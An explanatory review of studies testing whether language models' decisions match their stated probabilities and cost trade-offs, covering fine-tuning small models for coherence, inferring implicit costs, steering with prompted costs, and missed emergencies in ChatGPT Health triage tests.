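Some hospitals can't send patient records to an outside company, so they have to run a smaller model on their own computers. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin and colleagues tested six such models, three from the Gemma 4 family and three from Qwen3.5, with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They used 20 public datasets, mostly non-medical, and wrote short descriptions of ten cases from each. Every decision was between acting and holding back.

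They first asked for the probability five times without mentioning any action or cost, and took the average as the model's reference belief. In a new conversation, they gave the same description with a decision attached, and asked for a probability and an action together. This allowed them to measure two errors:

- Belief distortion error is the average distance between the reference belief and the probability given with the decision. The evidence hasn't changed, so any real movement is due to the costs or the wording.
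- Belief-conditional decision error is the share of actions that contradict the probability in the same answer. A model that shifts its probability but acts on the new one makes no error of this second kind.

Random variation alone produces some distortion. If a model's belief never moved but its single answers had a standard deviation of 10 points, the reference belief, as an average of five answers, would have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. A single answer would then differ from the reference belief by 8.7 points on average. Yamin and colleagues measured this floor for each model and removed it by subtracting squares, so an observed distance of 20 points would leave an excess of √(20² − 8.7²), or 18 points.

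Each decision appeared with five pairs of costs and in eight wordings, for a total of 16,000 prompts. The table shows four of the wordings, adapted to a heart patient and a threshold of 20%.

| Wording | If the model acts | If it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | pay 100 | lose 500 if she is ill |
| Bet | win 400 if she is ill, lose 100 if not | nothing |
| Fee | receive 500 if she is ill, nothing if not | receive 100 for certain |
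| Relative costs | an unnecessary action costs 1 | a miss costs 4 |

For the woman at 30%, acting is better in every row. The intervention costs 100, which is less than the expected loss of 150. The bet has an expected gain of 50, and the conditional fee is worth 150 on average, compared with a certain 100.

When the models had to answer without writing any reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their actions contradicted the probability in the same answer. Choosing at random between two options would produce a contradiction half the time. Among these models, the larger ones did little better than the smaller ones. Adding the decision also shifted the models' probabilities, with an excess distortion of 16 to 24 points. The measure ignores direction, so it doesn't show whether the models raised the probability when a miss would have serious consequences or shifted it unpredictably.

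Letting the models reason first helped some of them a lot. Gemma 4 12B and the two larger Qwen3.5 models contradicted themselves in only 5% to 8% of decisions, while the smaller models still did so in 15% to 50%. Reasoning didn't reliably make the probabilities more stable. The excess distortion was 10 to 27 points when the models reasoned, with or without a worked example.

Some of the errors may come from the prompts. The intervention wording presents the same loss twice, as averted by acting and as incurred by holding back. A model that counted the 500 both times would act from 10% upwards instead of 20%. This would be a misreading of the payoffs that a careful reader would avoid, and it would affect only some wordings. The measure also counts every contradiction equally. If wrongly flagging a patient carries a loss of 1 and wrongly clearing one a loss of 4, clearing a patient at 21% adds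 only 0.05 to the expected loss, while clearing one at 60% adds 2. A hospital should report the added loss as well as the share of contradictions.

### Training a small model to be coherent

Yamin and colleagues then tried to repair both faults by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the desired answers. The target answer in each example was the model's own reference belief, followed by the action that this belief and the stated costs imply. If a model's five answers about the woman averaged 30%, it was trained to keep saying 30% when costs appeared, to act when the threshold was 16.7% and to hold back when it was 50%. The training didn't use the actual diagnosis, so a model that badly underestimates the risk of heart disease would learn to underestimate it consistently.

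The researchers trained one version of each model to give only the probability and action, and another to write out its reasoning and the calculation first. To test what the models had learned, they excluded five topics from training entirely, including screening for heart disease, and left out two of the eight wordings at a time.

The short-answer training reduced contradictions in every model. The improvement carried over well to new subjects, where the error rate was within 3 percentage points of the rate on familiar subjects for five of the six models. It carried over less well to new wordings. The error rate rose moderately when training had included a similar wording, as when a model trained on questions about insurance was tested on questions about intervention. When training had included no wording of the same type, 16% to 43% of actions still contradicted the stated probability.

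Training with written reasoning gave the best results on familiar wordings, and the three models that had already reasoned well contradicted themselves less than 2% of the time. But on unfamiliar types of wording, Gemma 4 E4B and the two larger Qwen3.5 models did worse than before training. They had apparently learned to do the calculations for the payoffs they had seen, but had trouble recognizing which quantities mattered in a new arrangement.

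New subjects affected the stated probabilities more than new wordings did, the opposite of the pattern for actions. After short-answer training, the excess distortion was only 2 to 12 points. New wordings raised it by at most 2 points, but new subjects doubled or tripled it. A hospital training its own model would therefore need examples in its clinicians' wording to get the actions right, and examples of its own kinds of patient to keep the probabilities steady. The published results pool the five new subjects, so they don't give a separate figure for heart disease.

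Fine-tuning can also damage coherence. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asked models the same questions many times and looked for outright contradictions. Leading models seldom contradicted themselves, but models fine-tuned on narrow tasks often did, including on questions about AI safety. Researchers had trained those fine-tuned models to show particular behaviours, so the result may not apply to training aimed at coherence. The result is still a good reason to test a fine-tuned model on questions outside its training material.

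### Leaving out a cost

The threshold can't be calculated if either cost is missing, so a model should report the gap instead of guessing. To test this, Yamin and colleagues removed the cost of a false alarm, the cost of a miss, or both from half of the prompts. They replaced each missing cost with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as a statement that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. The model had to give a probability, identify any missing costs, and choose an action only if both costs were given.

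Without reasoning, the untrained models identified the situation correctly in 11% to 43% of cases. Half the prompts were complete, so a model that always answered "nothing is missing" would have been right 50% of the time. Reasoning or a worked example helped the larger models, but none got above 87%. After short-answer training, the smallest Gemma model reached 85% and the other five reached at least 93%. Gemma 4 12B reached 99.7%. There were only 16 irrelevant sentences, two for each wording, so the models may have improved partly by learning to recognize them. A real referral usually wouldn't contain a sentence like these to signal that the cost was missing.

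Training the models to spot missing costs had a drawback, because when the prompt was complete, they still chose an action that contradicted their stated probability in 12% to 27% of cases. Yamin and colleagues avoided this problem by combining two trained models. The first, called the gate, checks whether the prompt includes both costs. If either is missing, the gate reports its probability, names the missing cost and stops. If both are present, it passes the case to the second model, which was trained with written reasoning on complete problems only and gives its own probability and action.

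This routed system handled 88% to 99% of all cases correctly for five of the six model sizes. For the smallest Gemma model, its result was within two percentage points of the gate's alone. Routing doesn't reduce the second model's difficulty with new wordings. The two models may also give different probabilities for the same patient, in which case the second model's probability belongs with the recommendation.

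By this standard, a model should have refused to answer the February study's basic prompt, which stated no costs. Both tests are legitimate, but a model trained for one will behave strangely in the other. For example, a model that has learned to refuse whenever a cost is missing would appear to defer every patient in the February test.

### Stating the probability before deciding

Sun and colleagues compared two ways of asking for the probability and the action, either in separate conversations or in a single one where the model can see the probability it has just given. In their main test, the model reads a table of past cases with known outcomes, estimates the probability for a new case, and makes a decision under stated costs.

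With medium reasoning, GPT-5.5's action matched its stated probability in 98.4% of decisions made in a separate conversation and 99.8% of those made after stating the probability. With reasoning switched off, the match rate rose only from 87.0% to 89.9%. Mismatches became less frequent but more harmful on average, with the average loss from them rising slightly from 0.018 to 0.023 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible loss. Having its stated probability in the conversation therefore doesn't help a model much if it has trouble applying the losses assigned to wrong decisions.

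The results for Qwen3-8B, a small model, were more encouraging. Stating the probability first reduced its total loss on all three of Sun's tasks, which also included forecasting hail and reading clinical notes. The probabilities were no more accurate, because the model was answering the same question as before, so the whole improvement came from choosing better actions.

The clinical notes describe simulated patients whose true probability of pneumonia or a cold is known, and the model has to decide whether to send each patient for further evaluation. Sun and colleagues used these notes to compare four kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and learns from how each one scores. The table shows how much each kind reduced Qwen3-8B's total loss, on the same scale from 0 to 1. Each column compares the trained model with the untrained one under the same arrangement,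 so the two columns have different baselines.

| What the training rewarded | Deciding separately | Deciding after stating a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate probabilities | 0.025 | 0.037 |
| Good decisions | 0.180 | 0.073 |
| Both, on separate examples | 0.153 | 0.089 |
| An accurate probability, then an action that matches it | 0.042 | 0.114 |

Rewarding accurate probabilities improved them, but decisions improved much less because the model followed its probabilities less closely. Rewarding good decisions had the largest effect when the model decided separately, although its stated probabilities improved only a little. It had probably learned to decide directly from the notes, without using the probability it would report. Patients benefit from the better decisions, but the stated probability then explains less about the recommendation. Teaching the model to state a probability and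 act on it worked best when the test followed the same two steps, so a hospital should train and test a model the way its clinicians will use it.

The gains from rewarding decisions also carried over to problems with a third option, deferral, which was absent from training. This looks more hopeful than the poor transfer that Yamin and colleagues found, but the two studies changed different things. Sun's new problems had different thresholds or an extra action but still listed the penalty for each mistake, whereas Yamin's changed how the payoffs were described. It seems easier for a small model to adapt to new numbers than to pick out the relevant ones in an unfamiliar story.

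Another test raises the stakes in small steps. Sun and colleagues gave the models each case with nine thresholds, from 10% to 90%. A model that bases its decisions on one probability should act at the low thresholds, hold back at the high ones and switch only once. If it switches between 30% and 40%, its decisions imply a probability in that range, which the tester can compare with the one it stated. GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning switched consistently in every case, and its implied and stated probabilities were close. Without reasoning, it was consistent in 82% to 90% of cases, depending on how many facts described each one. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, also without reasoning, was consistent in only 45% to 71%.

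*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same kind of mismatch by testing whether models bet in the direction of their stated beliefs. According to Sun and colleagues, the paper found that well-calibrated confidence doesn't necessarily lead to consistent actions. Checking only the direction of a bet is a coarse test for medicine, where the right action often goes against the likelier outcome. The woman with a 30% chance of being ill is probably well, but a bet on illness that pays 4 to 1 is still worth taking. A model that always bet on the likelier outcome would seem consistent at even odds, but it would miss many ill patients when a missed illness does serious harm.

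### Reconciling the results for strong and small models

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about coherence in a non-medical setting. They offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure, and asked them to estimate their chance of success and accept or decline. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated chances, but all the models were overconfident. Several accepted too many contracts and made little or no profit.

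Whether a mismatch between a model's choices and its stated probabilities counts as an error depends partly on whether the analysis lets the model's attitude to risk vary. Barkan and colleagues estimated each model's attitude to risk from its choices. After seeing some failures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut the share of contracts it accepted to about half, the ideal rate, while its stated chance of success fell much less. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as strong aversion to risk. The model may instead have been acting on a lower chance of success than it reported, and we can't tell which from its choices alone. When the prompt sets the stakes and the tester judges the model's choices by them, as Yamin and colleagues did, this kind of mismatch counts as an error.

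Much of the remaining contrast between strong and small models comes from whether they could reason before answering. Smolin and Wilder asked for reasoning in all 16 questions, while the worst results for small models come from prompts that forbade it. Without reasoning, 13% of GPT-5.5's decisions were mismatched, compared with fewer than 2% with it. Three of the six small models had mismatch rates of only 5% to 8% once they could reason. These percentages come from different problems, so they don't show that a small model with reasoning is better than a large one without it. But they suggest that a hospital shouldn't judge any model from answers given without reasoning, unless it plans to use the model that way.

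Size or general ability still matters. The smallest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models often gave contradictory answers even with reasoning, and Gemma 3 4B responded poorly to stated thresholds although it reasoned every time. The small models were also tested on harder wordings. Smolin and Wilder's prompts gave a threshold, a cost ratio or a simple bet, and nobody has published results for GPT-5.6 Terra on the contingent fees and asset sales that the small models failed on after training.

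The larger gap in the evidence on strong models is whether stakes distort their beliefs. Neither Smolin and Wilder nor Sun and colleagues asked for a probability in a prompt that also stated costs. GPT-5.5's consistent switching is reassuring, because if the stakes had changed its belief much, the switching point would usually have moved away from the stated probability. A hospital could easily check for distortion directly by asking for each patient's probability five times without costs and five times with them, in separate conversations. If single answers have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so a shift of 8 points in one patient is weak evidence of distortion. Over 50 patients with the same costs, chance would rarely move the average difference by more than 2 points. The hospital should analyze prompts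 that assign a high cost to a miss separately from those that assign a high cost to a false alarm, because shifts in opposite directions would cancel out.

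## Finding out which costs a model acts on, and telling it which to use

Most people who ask a model for a diagnosis don't say how bad each mistake would be. The model's answers still trade one mistake off against another, and a hospital that relies on them accepts that trade-off without knowing what it is. In the May study, Yamin and colleagues tried to measure the trade-off by inferring the costs that best explained each model's choices. They compared these with the costs the model gave when asked, and tested whether a prompt could make it use different ones. The tasks and models were the same as in the February study.

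### Recovering costs from choices

For a patient with stated probability p, diagnosis has an expected loss of (1 − p) × c_FP, clearance has one of p × c_FN, and deferral costs c_defer. If a model always took the action with the smallest expected loss, a tester could read the costs from the probabilities at which its choice changes. Real choices are partly random, so the researchers assume that the model takes action a with probability

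Pr(a | p) = exp(−L_a(p) / β) / Σ exp(−L_b(p) / β),

where L_a(p) is the expected loss of action a, the sum runs over all three actions, and β is the amount of randomness. This is the multinomial logit model, which economists commonly use to infer what people value from what they choose. The logarithmic penalty described earlier leads to the same formula.

Suppose a model gives 100 invented patients each of three stated probabilities, and makes these choices.

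| Stated probability | Clear | Diagnose | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74 | 4 | 22 |
| 30% | 4 | 30 | 66 |
| 70% | 0 | 69 | 31 |

Dividing the number deferred by the number diagnosed cancels the sum in the formula and leaves

ln(deferred / diagnosed) = ((1 − p) × c_FP − c_defer) / β.

With β set to 1 for now, the left side at 30% is ln(66/30), or 0.79, so 0.7 × c_FP − c_defer = 0.79. At 70%, it is ln(31/69), or −0.80, so 0.3 × c_FP − c_defer = −0.80. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.4 × c_FP = 1.59, so c_FP is about 4 and c_defer about 2. Comparing deferrals with clearances at 30% in the same way gives a c_FN of about 16. The model therefore acts as if a missed disease is four times as bad as a false alarm, and a deferral half as bad as a false alarm. As a check, the clearances and deferrals at 5% give a c_FN of 15.6.

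Real data contain many different probabilities, and no set of costs fits all of them exactly. The researchers' software searches for the costs that make the observed choices most likely, a method called maximum likelihood.

We can infer only the ratios between the costs from a model's choices. The formula depends only on each loss divided by β, so raising all the costs by the same factor has the same effect as reducing randomness. For example, costs of 4, 16 and 2 with β at 1 produce the same choices as costs of 1, 4 and 0.5 with β at 0.25. Yamin and colleagues therefore fix β at 1 and report two ratios, c_FN / c_FP and c_defer / c_FP.

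### Inferred and self-reported costs

To test how well the inferred costs described a model, the researchers combined them with its stated probabilities, worked out the best action for each patient, and counted how often the model had taken it. They did the same with the costs the model named itself, both for the condition in general and for each patient in a sample. They also inferred new costs after adding a probability to the decision prompt. The table shows the share of decisions that matched.

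| Model | Self-reported, general | Self-reported, per patient | Inferred | Inferred, own probability supplied | Inferred, reference probability supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% | 87% | 90% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% | 85% | 91% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% | 95% | 99% |

Self-reported costs matched 24% to 60% of decisions, and inferred costs matched 61% to 82%. Inferred costs with a supplied probability matched 85% to 100%. All four models tended to report a higher cost for a missed disease relative to a false alarm than their choices implied. Both GPT-5 settings also overstated the cost of deferral.

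Much of the advantage of inferred costs comes from the diabetes task. Without it, the gap between the inferred and general self-reported costs shrinks from 17 to 9 percentage points for GPT-5 with high reasoning. For Llama, the advantage reverses, with the costs it gave for each patient matching 67% of its decisions on the other three tasks and the inferred costs matching 57%. This can happen because maximum likelihood selects the costs that make the whole set of choices most probable, and those costs don't always match the most decisions.

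The prompt asks what the relative costs "should be", either in a decision support system or for a specific patient, not which costs explain the model's own decisions. A doctor could sincerely say that a missed disease should count ten times as much as a false alarm, and still practise less cautiously. The low match rates therefore show that the models don't follow the standard they recommend, but are weaker evidence that the models misdescribe their own behaviour. A tester could check for misdescription by showing the model some of its past decisions and asking which costs would explain them.

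A small error in a self-reported cost can greatly reduce the match. Suppose a model defers every patient and reports costs of 1 for a false alarm, 5 for a missed disease and 1 for a deferral. With those costs, deferral is never the best action, because the better of the two diagnoses has an expected cost of at most 5/6, so the match is 0%. If the model had reported 0.1 for a deferral, deferral would be best for every patient with a disease probability between 2% and 90%, and nearly every decision might match. This could explain the results for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes, where both kinds of self-report matched 0% of decisions and the inferred costs matched 98.6%.

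### When a model almost always defers

The 98.6% match rate may be one of the least informative results in the study, even though it looks like the best. Yamin and colleagues found that several models almost always deferred on some tasks when the prompt gave neither costs nor a probability, which pushed the inferred cost of deferral close to zero. In the revised February study, they also found that knowing this model's action improved the prediction of diabetes by 0.00%, as one would expect if the action hardly ever changed. If a model defers 98% of patients, the rule "defer everyone" matches 98% of its decisions without using any probabilities. A match rate therefore needs to be compared with how often the model takes its most common action.

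Near-constant deferral also makes the costs of the two errors very hard to estimate. Suppose a model defers every patient, all with stated probabilities between 1% and 99%. If deferral costs 0.01 and a false alarm costs 1, then costs of 1, 4 and 100 for a missed disease all fit these decisions perfectly. The estimate of c_FN / c_FP therefore depends entirely on the few patients the model doesn't defer. If it diagnoses a few patients but never clears one, the fit keeps improving as the cost of a miss rises, so the software's estimate depends on where it stops searching.

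The model also gave a forced answer for every patient it deferred, which allows a partial remedy. A tester could estimate c_FN / c_FP from the forced answers for all patients, and use the deferrals only to estimate c_defer. The forced question would need rewording first, because a model that takes the word "likely" literally will answer "yes" only when it puts the probability above 50%.

The same wording makes the very high match rates in the last two columns hard to interpret. Models deferred less when the prompt included a probability, and the inferred cost of deferral rose. A model told that the probability is 62% and asked if the patient is likely to be ill only needs to compare 62 with 50. If it also stops deferring, equal costs for the two errors and a high cost for deferral will reproduce all its answers. The 100% match for GPT-5 with high reasoning shows that its answers followed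 a simple rule, but it could be applying the definition of "likely" rather than weighing the harm to patients.

### Steering a model with stated costs

A hospital that dislikes the costs a model acts on can state others in the prompt. To test whether this works, Yamin and colleagues supplied several sets of costs, inferred the costs again from the new decisions, and measured how far each ratio had moved from its old value towards the instructed one. They used logarithms, so that doubling a ratio counts as much as halving it:

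progress = ln(new / old) / ln(instructed / old).

Suppose a model's choices first imply that a missed disease is twice as bad as a false alarm, and the prompt then says it is eight times as bad. If the new choices imply a ratio of 4, progress is 0.5, or halfway. At 16, progress is 1.5 because the model has overshot, and at 1 it is −0.5 because the model has moved the wrong way. The researchers counted progress from 0.8 to 1.2 as on target, which here means a new ratio of about 6 to 10.6.

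Most ratios moved in the right direction, but by very different amounts. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to reach the target and moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 moved the wrong way in 25% of settings and was the most likely to move too little. Llama was the most likely to overshoot, and DeepSeek R1 was the most likely to move the wrong way.

This measure becomes unstable when a model already acts on costs close to the instructed ones. If the old ratio is 7 and the instructed one is 8, a slight drop to 6 gives a progress score of about −1.2, which looks like a serious failure. For a model that almost always deferred, the inferred deferral cost starts near zero, so almost any prompt that makes it defer less will move that cost in the right direction. The example reply in the cost prompt could be enough to do this, because it shows the model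 deciding instead of deferring. This may be why the ratio for missed disease moved in the wrong direction more often than the ratio for deferral.

Stating costs in the prompt can also change the probability a model gives. The researchers asked for probabilities with and without stated costs, and the two answers typically differed by 11 points for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 14 with minimal reasoning, 16 for DeepSeek R1 and 22 for Llama. Repeated answers without stated costs varied by 9 to 11 points, so random variation alone would produce differences of roughly 13 to 16. By this rough comparison, neither GPT-5 setting shows a clear shift, DeepSeek shows a modest one and Llama a large one. This is some evidence that stakes don't much distort a stronger model's beliefs, but GPT-5 is the only stronger model in the study, and averaging over all the cost settings could hide shifts in particular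 ones.

### Predicting how much a prompt will help

Inferred costs would be more useful if a hospital could use them to predict how much it would gain from a prompt. Suppose a hospital uses losses of 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed disease and 0.5 for a deferral. It simulates the decisions a model would make if it acted on its stated probabilities and inferred costs, and finds a total loss of 80 over a set of patients. Replacing the inferred costs with the hospital's lowers the simulated loss to 48, a predicted reduction of 40%. The hospital then gives the real model these costs, and its actual loss falls from 85 to 60, a reduction of 29%. Yamin and colleagues made this comparison for each combination of model, task and set of costs, then correlated the predicted reductions with the actual ones. They did the same for prompts that supplied the reference probability.

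| Prompt supplies | What the simulation changes | Correlation with actual benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | Costs, to the instructed ones | 0.56 |
| Costs | Costs, to those inferred after the prompt | 0.91 |
| Reference probability | Probability only | −0.26 |
| Reference probability | Probability, and costs to those inferred after the prompt | 0.75 |

Cost prompts tended to help most where the model's inferred costs were furthest from suitable ones, but with a correlation of 0.56, the prediction accounts for only about 31% of the variation in benefit. The correlation rises to 0.91 when the prediction uses the costs inferred after the prompt. So most of the error in the original prediction arose because the models adopted the instructed costs imperfectly, and their new decisions still fitted a set of costs reasonably well. A hospital deciding whether to write the prompt has only the weaker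 prediction, because the stronger one uses decisions that the model makes after receiving the prompt.

The prediction failed for probability prompts. The correlation was −0.26, so the benefit was, if anything, slightly smaller where correcting the probabilities should have helped most. Allowing the costs to change as well raised the correlation to 0.75. Supplying a probability therefore corrects the model's estimate and also changes how readily the model defers.

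The case of the 58-year-old woman shows how this could do harm. Without a probability in the prompt, the model might defer her case, at a cost of 0.5. If a hospital then adds the output of a good risk calculator, 30%, the model answers that she is not likely to have heart disease, which clears her at an expected loss of 1.2. The decision is worse even though the model has better information. A hospital that adds risk scores to its prompts should state the costs in the same prompt and check how often the model defers.

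### A consumer tool that missed emergencies

Emergency triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care, provided a second and more encouraging test of steering. The cases come from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, within days of its launch on 7 January 2026. Its 60 short patient descriptions, or vignettes, covered 30 scenarios, each written once with symptoms and history only and once with measurements such as laboratory results. Each vignette had 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a remark offered false reassurance or false alarm. The service had to answer with one letter, from A for monitoring at home to D for going to the emergency department now.

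Three physicians had set the correct answers. In 33 of the 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), the service told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. It also told 65% of patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, though it sent none of them to the emergency department. The patient's race and sex had no significant effect, and misleading remarks had one only in cases where the physicians had accepted two adjacent answers.

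The 64 emergency responses came from only four vignettes, two about an asthma attack and two about diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 missed emergencies. The service missed no emergencies in 128 responses to textbook cases such as stroke and anaphylaxis. A peer reviewer of Ramaswamy and colleagues pointed out that the service therefore seemed to do better on emergencies than the main figure suggested. The reviewer added that the 960 responses are not separate tests if the variations barely affect the answers.

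The service's explanations suggest that it noticed the danger. In one asthma case it correctly described the raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing ventilation, but then noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and recommended waiting. A doctor who gave that answer might be underestimating the risk, or might recognize it but want too much certainty before sending someone to hospital.

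According to Medical Economics, an OpenAI spokesperson objected to the method, arguing that the service is designed for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for a single recommendation from a single prompt. Healthcare Brew (2026) quotes the company as saying the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment".

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) replied in more detail in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the same vignettes, without the variations in race, sex and so on, to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and changed the format of the question and answer. The table shows how many responses rated each emergency as less urgent than D. Two language models converted the free-text answers to letters, and the free-text column gives a range where they disagreed.

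| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, 16 versions | Six models, original prompt | Six models, free text | Six models, patient's wording and one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4–5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| DKA, with laboratory results | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6–9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
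| All four | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

In every free-text answer that missed an emergency, the advice was to see a doctor soon, usually the same day. For DKA, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones now, and to go to the emergency department if they were high or couldn't be checked. Scoring this as C ignores the condition. Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of the free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the patient still had to check or report. The physician who audited a sample of the answers also disagreed with the D label for asthma.

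Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued in an earlier version that letting models answer naturally fixes the problem. They withdrew that claim after free text did slightly worse than the original prompt on the full set (79% correct against 82%). The effect of the format also depends on the model. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), multiple choice helped two open models and hurt a smaller one.

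These results show that the 52% applies to one product, two illnesses and one way of answering. They don't show that ChatGPT Health was safe in January, because the researchers couldn't test the service itself. Newer models still miss some urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that, on a set of respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that wasn't urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11.

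### Giving triage models explicit costs

In July 2026, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues used these vignettes in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* to test whether the missed emergencies came from poor estimates of risk or from the costs the model acted on. They tested six models at three reasoning settings each, for 18 configurations in total. The models were GPT-5-mini, which ChatGPT Health reportedly used, the larger GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash.

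For each case, they asked the model in one conversation how likely the patient was to need emergency care. In another, they asked whether the patient should go to the emergency department now, yes or no. They repeated the second question with seven cost ratios, which ranged from a missed emergency being a hundredth as bad as an unnecessary referral to a hundred times as bad. At these ratios, the probability of needing emergency care above which the model should refer the patient ranges from 99% down to 1%. The prompt also told the model to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost.

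The main analysis used 576 case versions, 64 of them emergencies. It left out 384 in which the physicians had accepted either the emergency department or a doctor within 48 hours. A broader analysis restored these and added 288 versions of further scenarios, which Ramaswamy and colleagues list in their supplement as four textbook emergencies and five cases of suicidal thoughts. This brought the total to 1,248 versions, of which 640 counted as emergencies.

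All the models ranked the cases well, with AUROCs of at least 0.95 in the main analysis and 0.86 to 0.94 in the broader one. They differed in how readily they referred patients. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of the emergencies while sending about 10% of the other patients to the emergency department. With no costs in the prompt, the other models in the main comparison caught 94% to 100% and unnecessarily referred 12% to 28%.

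When GPT-5-mini's prompt stated that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. In the broader analysis, the share rose by about 30%, with slightly more unnecessary referrals. Across all models, stating how bad each error was could raise the share caught to nearly 100%. Ratios that put more weight on unnecessary referrals generally made the models refer fewer patients, so the models were evidently responding to the numbers and not just becoming more cautious whenever a prompt mentioned errors.

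Yamin and colleagues conclude that an implicit preference against unnecessary referrals can explain much of the under-triage, but their own results make this less certain. If a model only changes its threshold, it catches more emergencies by referring more people, so some of the extra referrals should be unnecessary. If it catches more emergencies without more unnecessary referrals, its earlier decisions were worse than its probabilities allowed. The researchers acknowledge that ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same rate of unnecessary referrals. They suggest this may be because the service didn't act on a single consistent set of costs.

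They also inferred the costs each configuration acted on by default, and every configuration treated a missed emergency as worse than an unnecessary referral. This seems inconsistent with the idea that the same underlying model made ChatGPT Health too reluctant to refer. But the service has instructions and safeguards that OpenAI hasn't published, and it chose among four letters instead of answering yes or no. Either difference could have changed its behaviour. The cost explanation is plausible, but nobody can test it directly because the January version is no longer available.

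The high AUROCs in the main analysis warrant similar caution because the models only had to rank four emergency vignettes above 32 others, each in 16 versions. A hospital would see many more kinds of emergency, including some that the models might consistently rank too low.

### Correcting the instructed costs for bad probabilities

Most of the triage models stated poorly calibrated probabilities, which affects what an inferred cost ratio means. Suppose a model states twice the true risk. A hospital that considers a missed emergency five times as bad as an unnecessary referral wants to refer patients whose true risk is at least 17%. The model states 33% for a patient at that threshold, and a threshold of 33% corresponds to a ratio of 2. The hospital would get the decisions it wants by telling the model to use a ratio of 2. If the model instead applied a ratio of 5 to its inflated probabilities,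 it would refer patients whose true risk was only about 8%.

Yamin and colleagues propose choosing a threshold using cases that local clinicians have reviewed. The hospital decides on its real cost ratio, tries every threshold on the model's stated probabilities, and keeps the one with the lowest total cost. It can then put the equivalent ratio in the prompt, or apply the threshold itself and use the model only for the probability. The second option is more dependable because the model doesn't have to follow an instruction about costs. The hospital should test the threshold on a separate set of patients and repeat the exercise when the model changes. If the reviewed cases include only a few emergencies, one unusual patient can change the threshold a lot.

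How closely the models followed the instructed cost ratio depended on the model and on whether it used reasoning. GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning followed it closely over most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models without reasoning hardly responded. The Claude models always adjusted in the right direction but too little, especially at the extremes. Stating a probability threshold instead of a cost ratio gave similar results.

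Some of the shortfall at the extremes could come from the measurement. Ratios of 10 and 100 imply thresholds of 9% and 1%. If a model rarely gives a probability between the two, it will make almost the same decisions under both instructions, and a tester can't tell from those decisions which ratio it was using.

### Why triage models seemed easier to steer

In the May study, the models often failed to match the instructed costs or shifted in the wrong direction, while the better triage models in the July study followed them closely. The study designs differed in several ways, each of which could have made the triage task easier.

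| | Diagnosis, May | Triage, July |
|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | Diagnose, clear or defer | Refer to the emergency department or not |
| Question | Is the patient likely to have the condition? | Should the patient go now? |
| Instruction | Consider these losses | Choose the lowest expected cost |
| Ratios to recover | Two | One |
| Patient description | A few facts in a sentence | A vignette with symptoms and history |
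| Strongest models | GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 | GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro |

The extra action probably matters because a triage model has to apply only one threshold, while a diagnostic model that can defer has to apply two. The May prompt also split the decision into two questions. A model might use the stated costs to choose between diagnosis and clearance, but answer the question of whether it can decide based on its confidence. Its deferrals would then hardly change with the cost of deferring.

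The July prompt was also less ambiguous, because it asked about an action and specified how to use the costs. In May, a model could take the losses into account and still answer literally whether disease was likely. Instructions can make a large difference even when they don't mention costs. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked models to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon the patient needed care, GPT-5.3 Instant gave an acceptable answer in 90% of free-text cases, compared with 74% without the instruction. That was a single run, but it suggests that clear wording could account for part of July's advantage.

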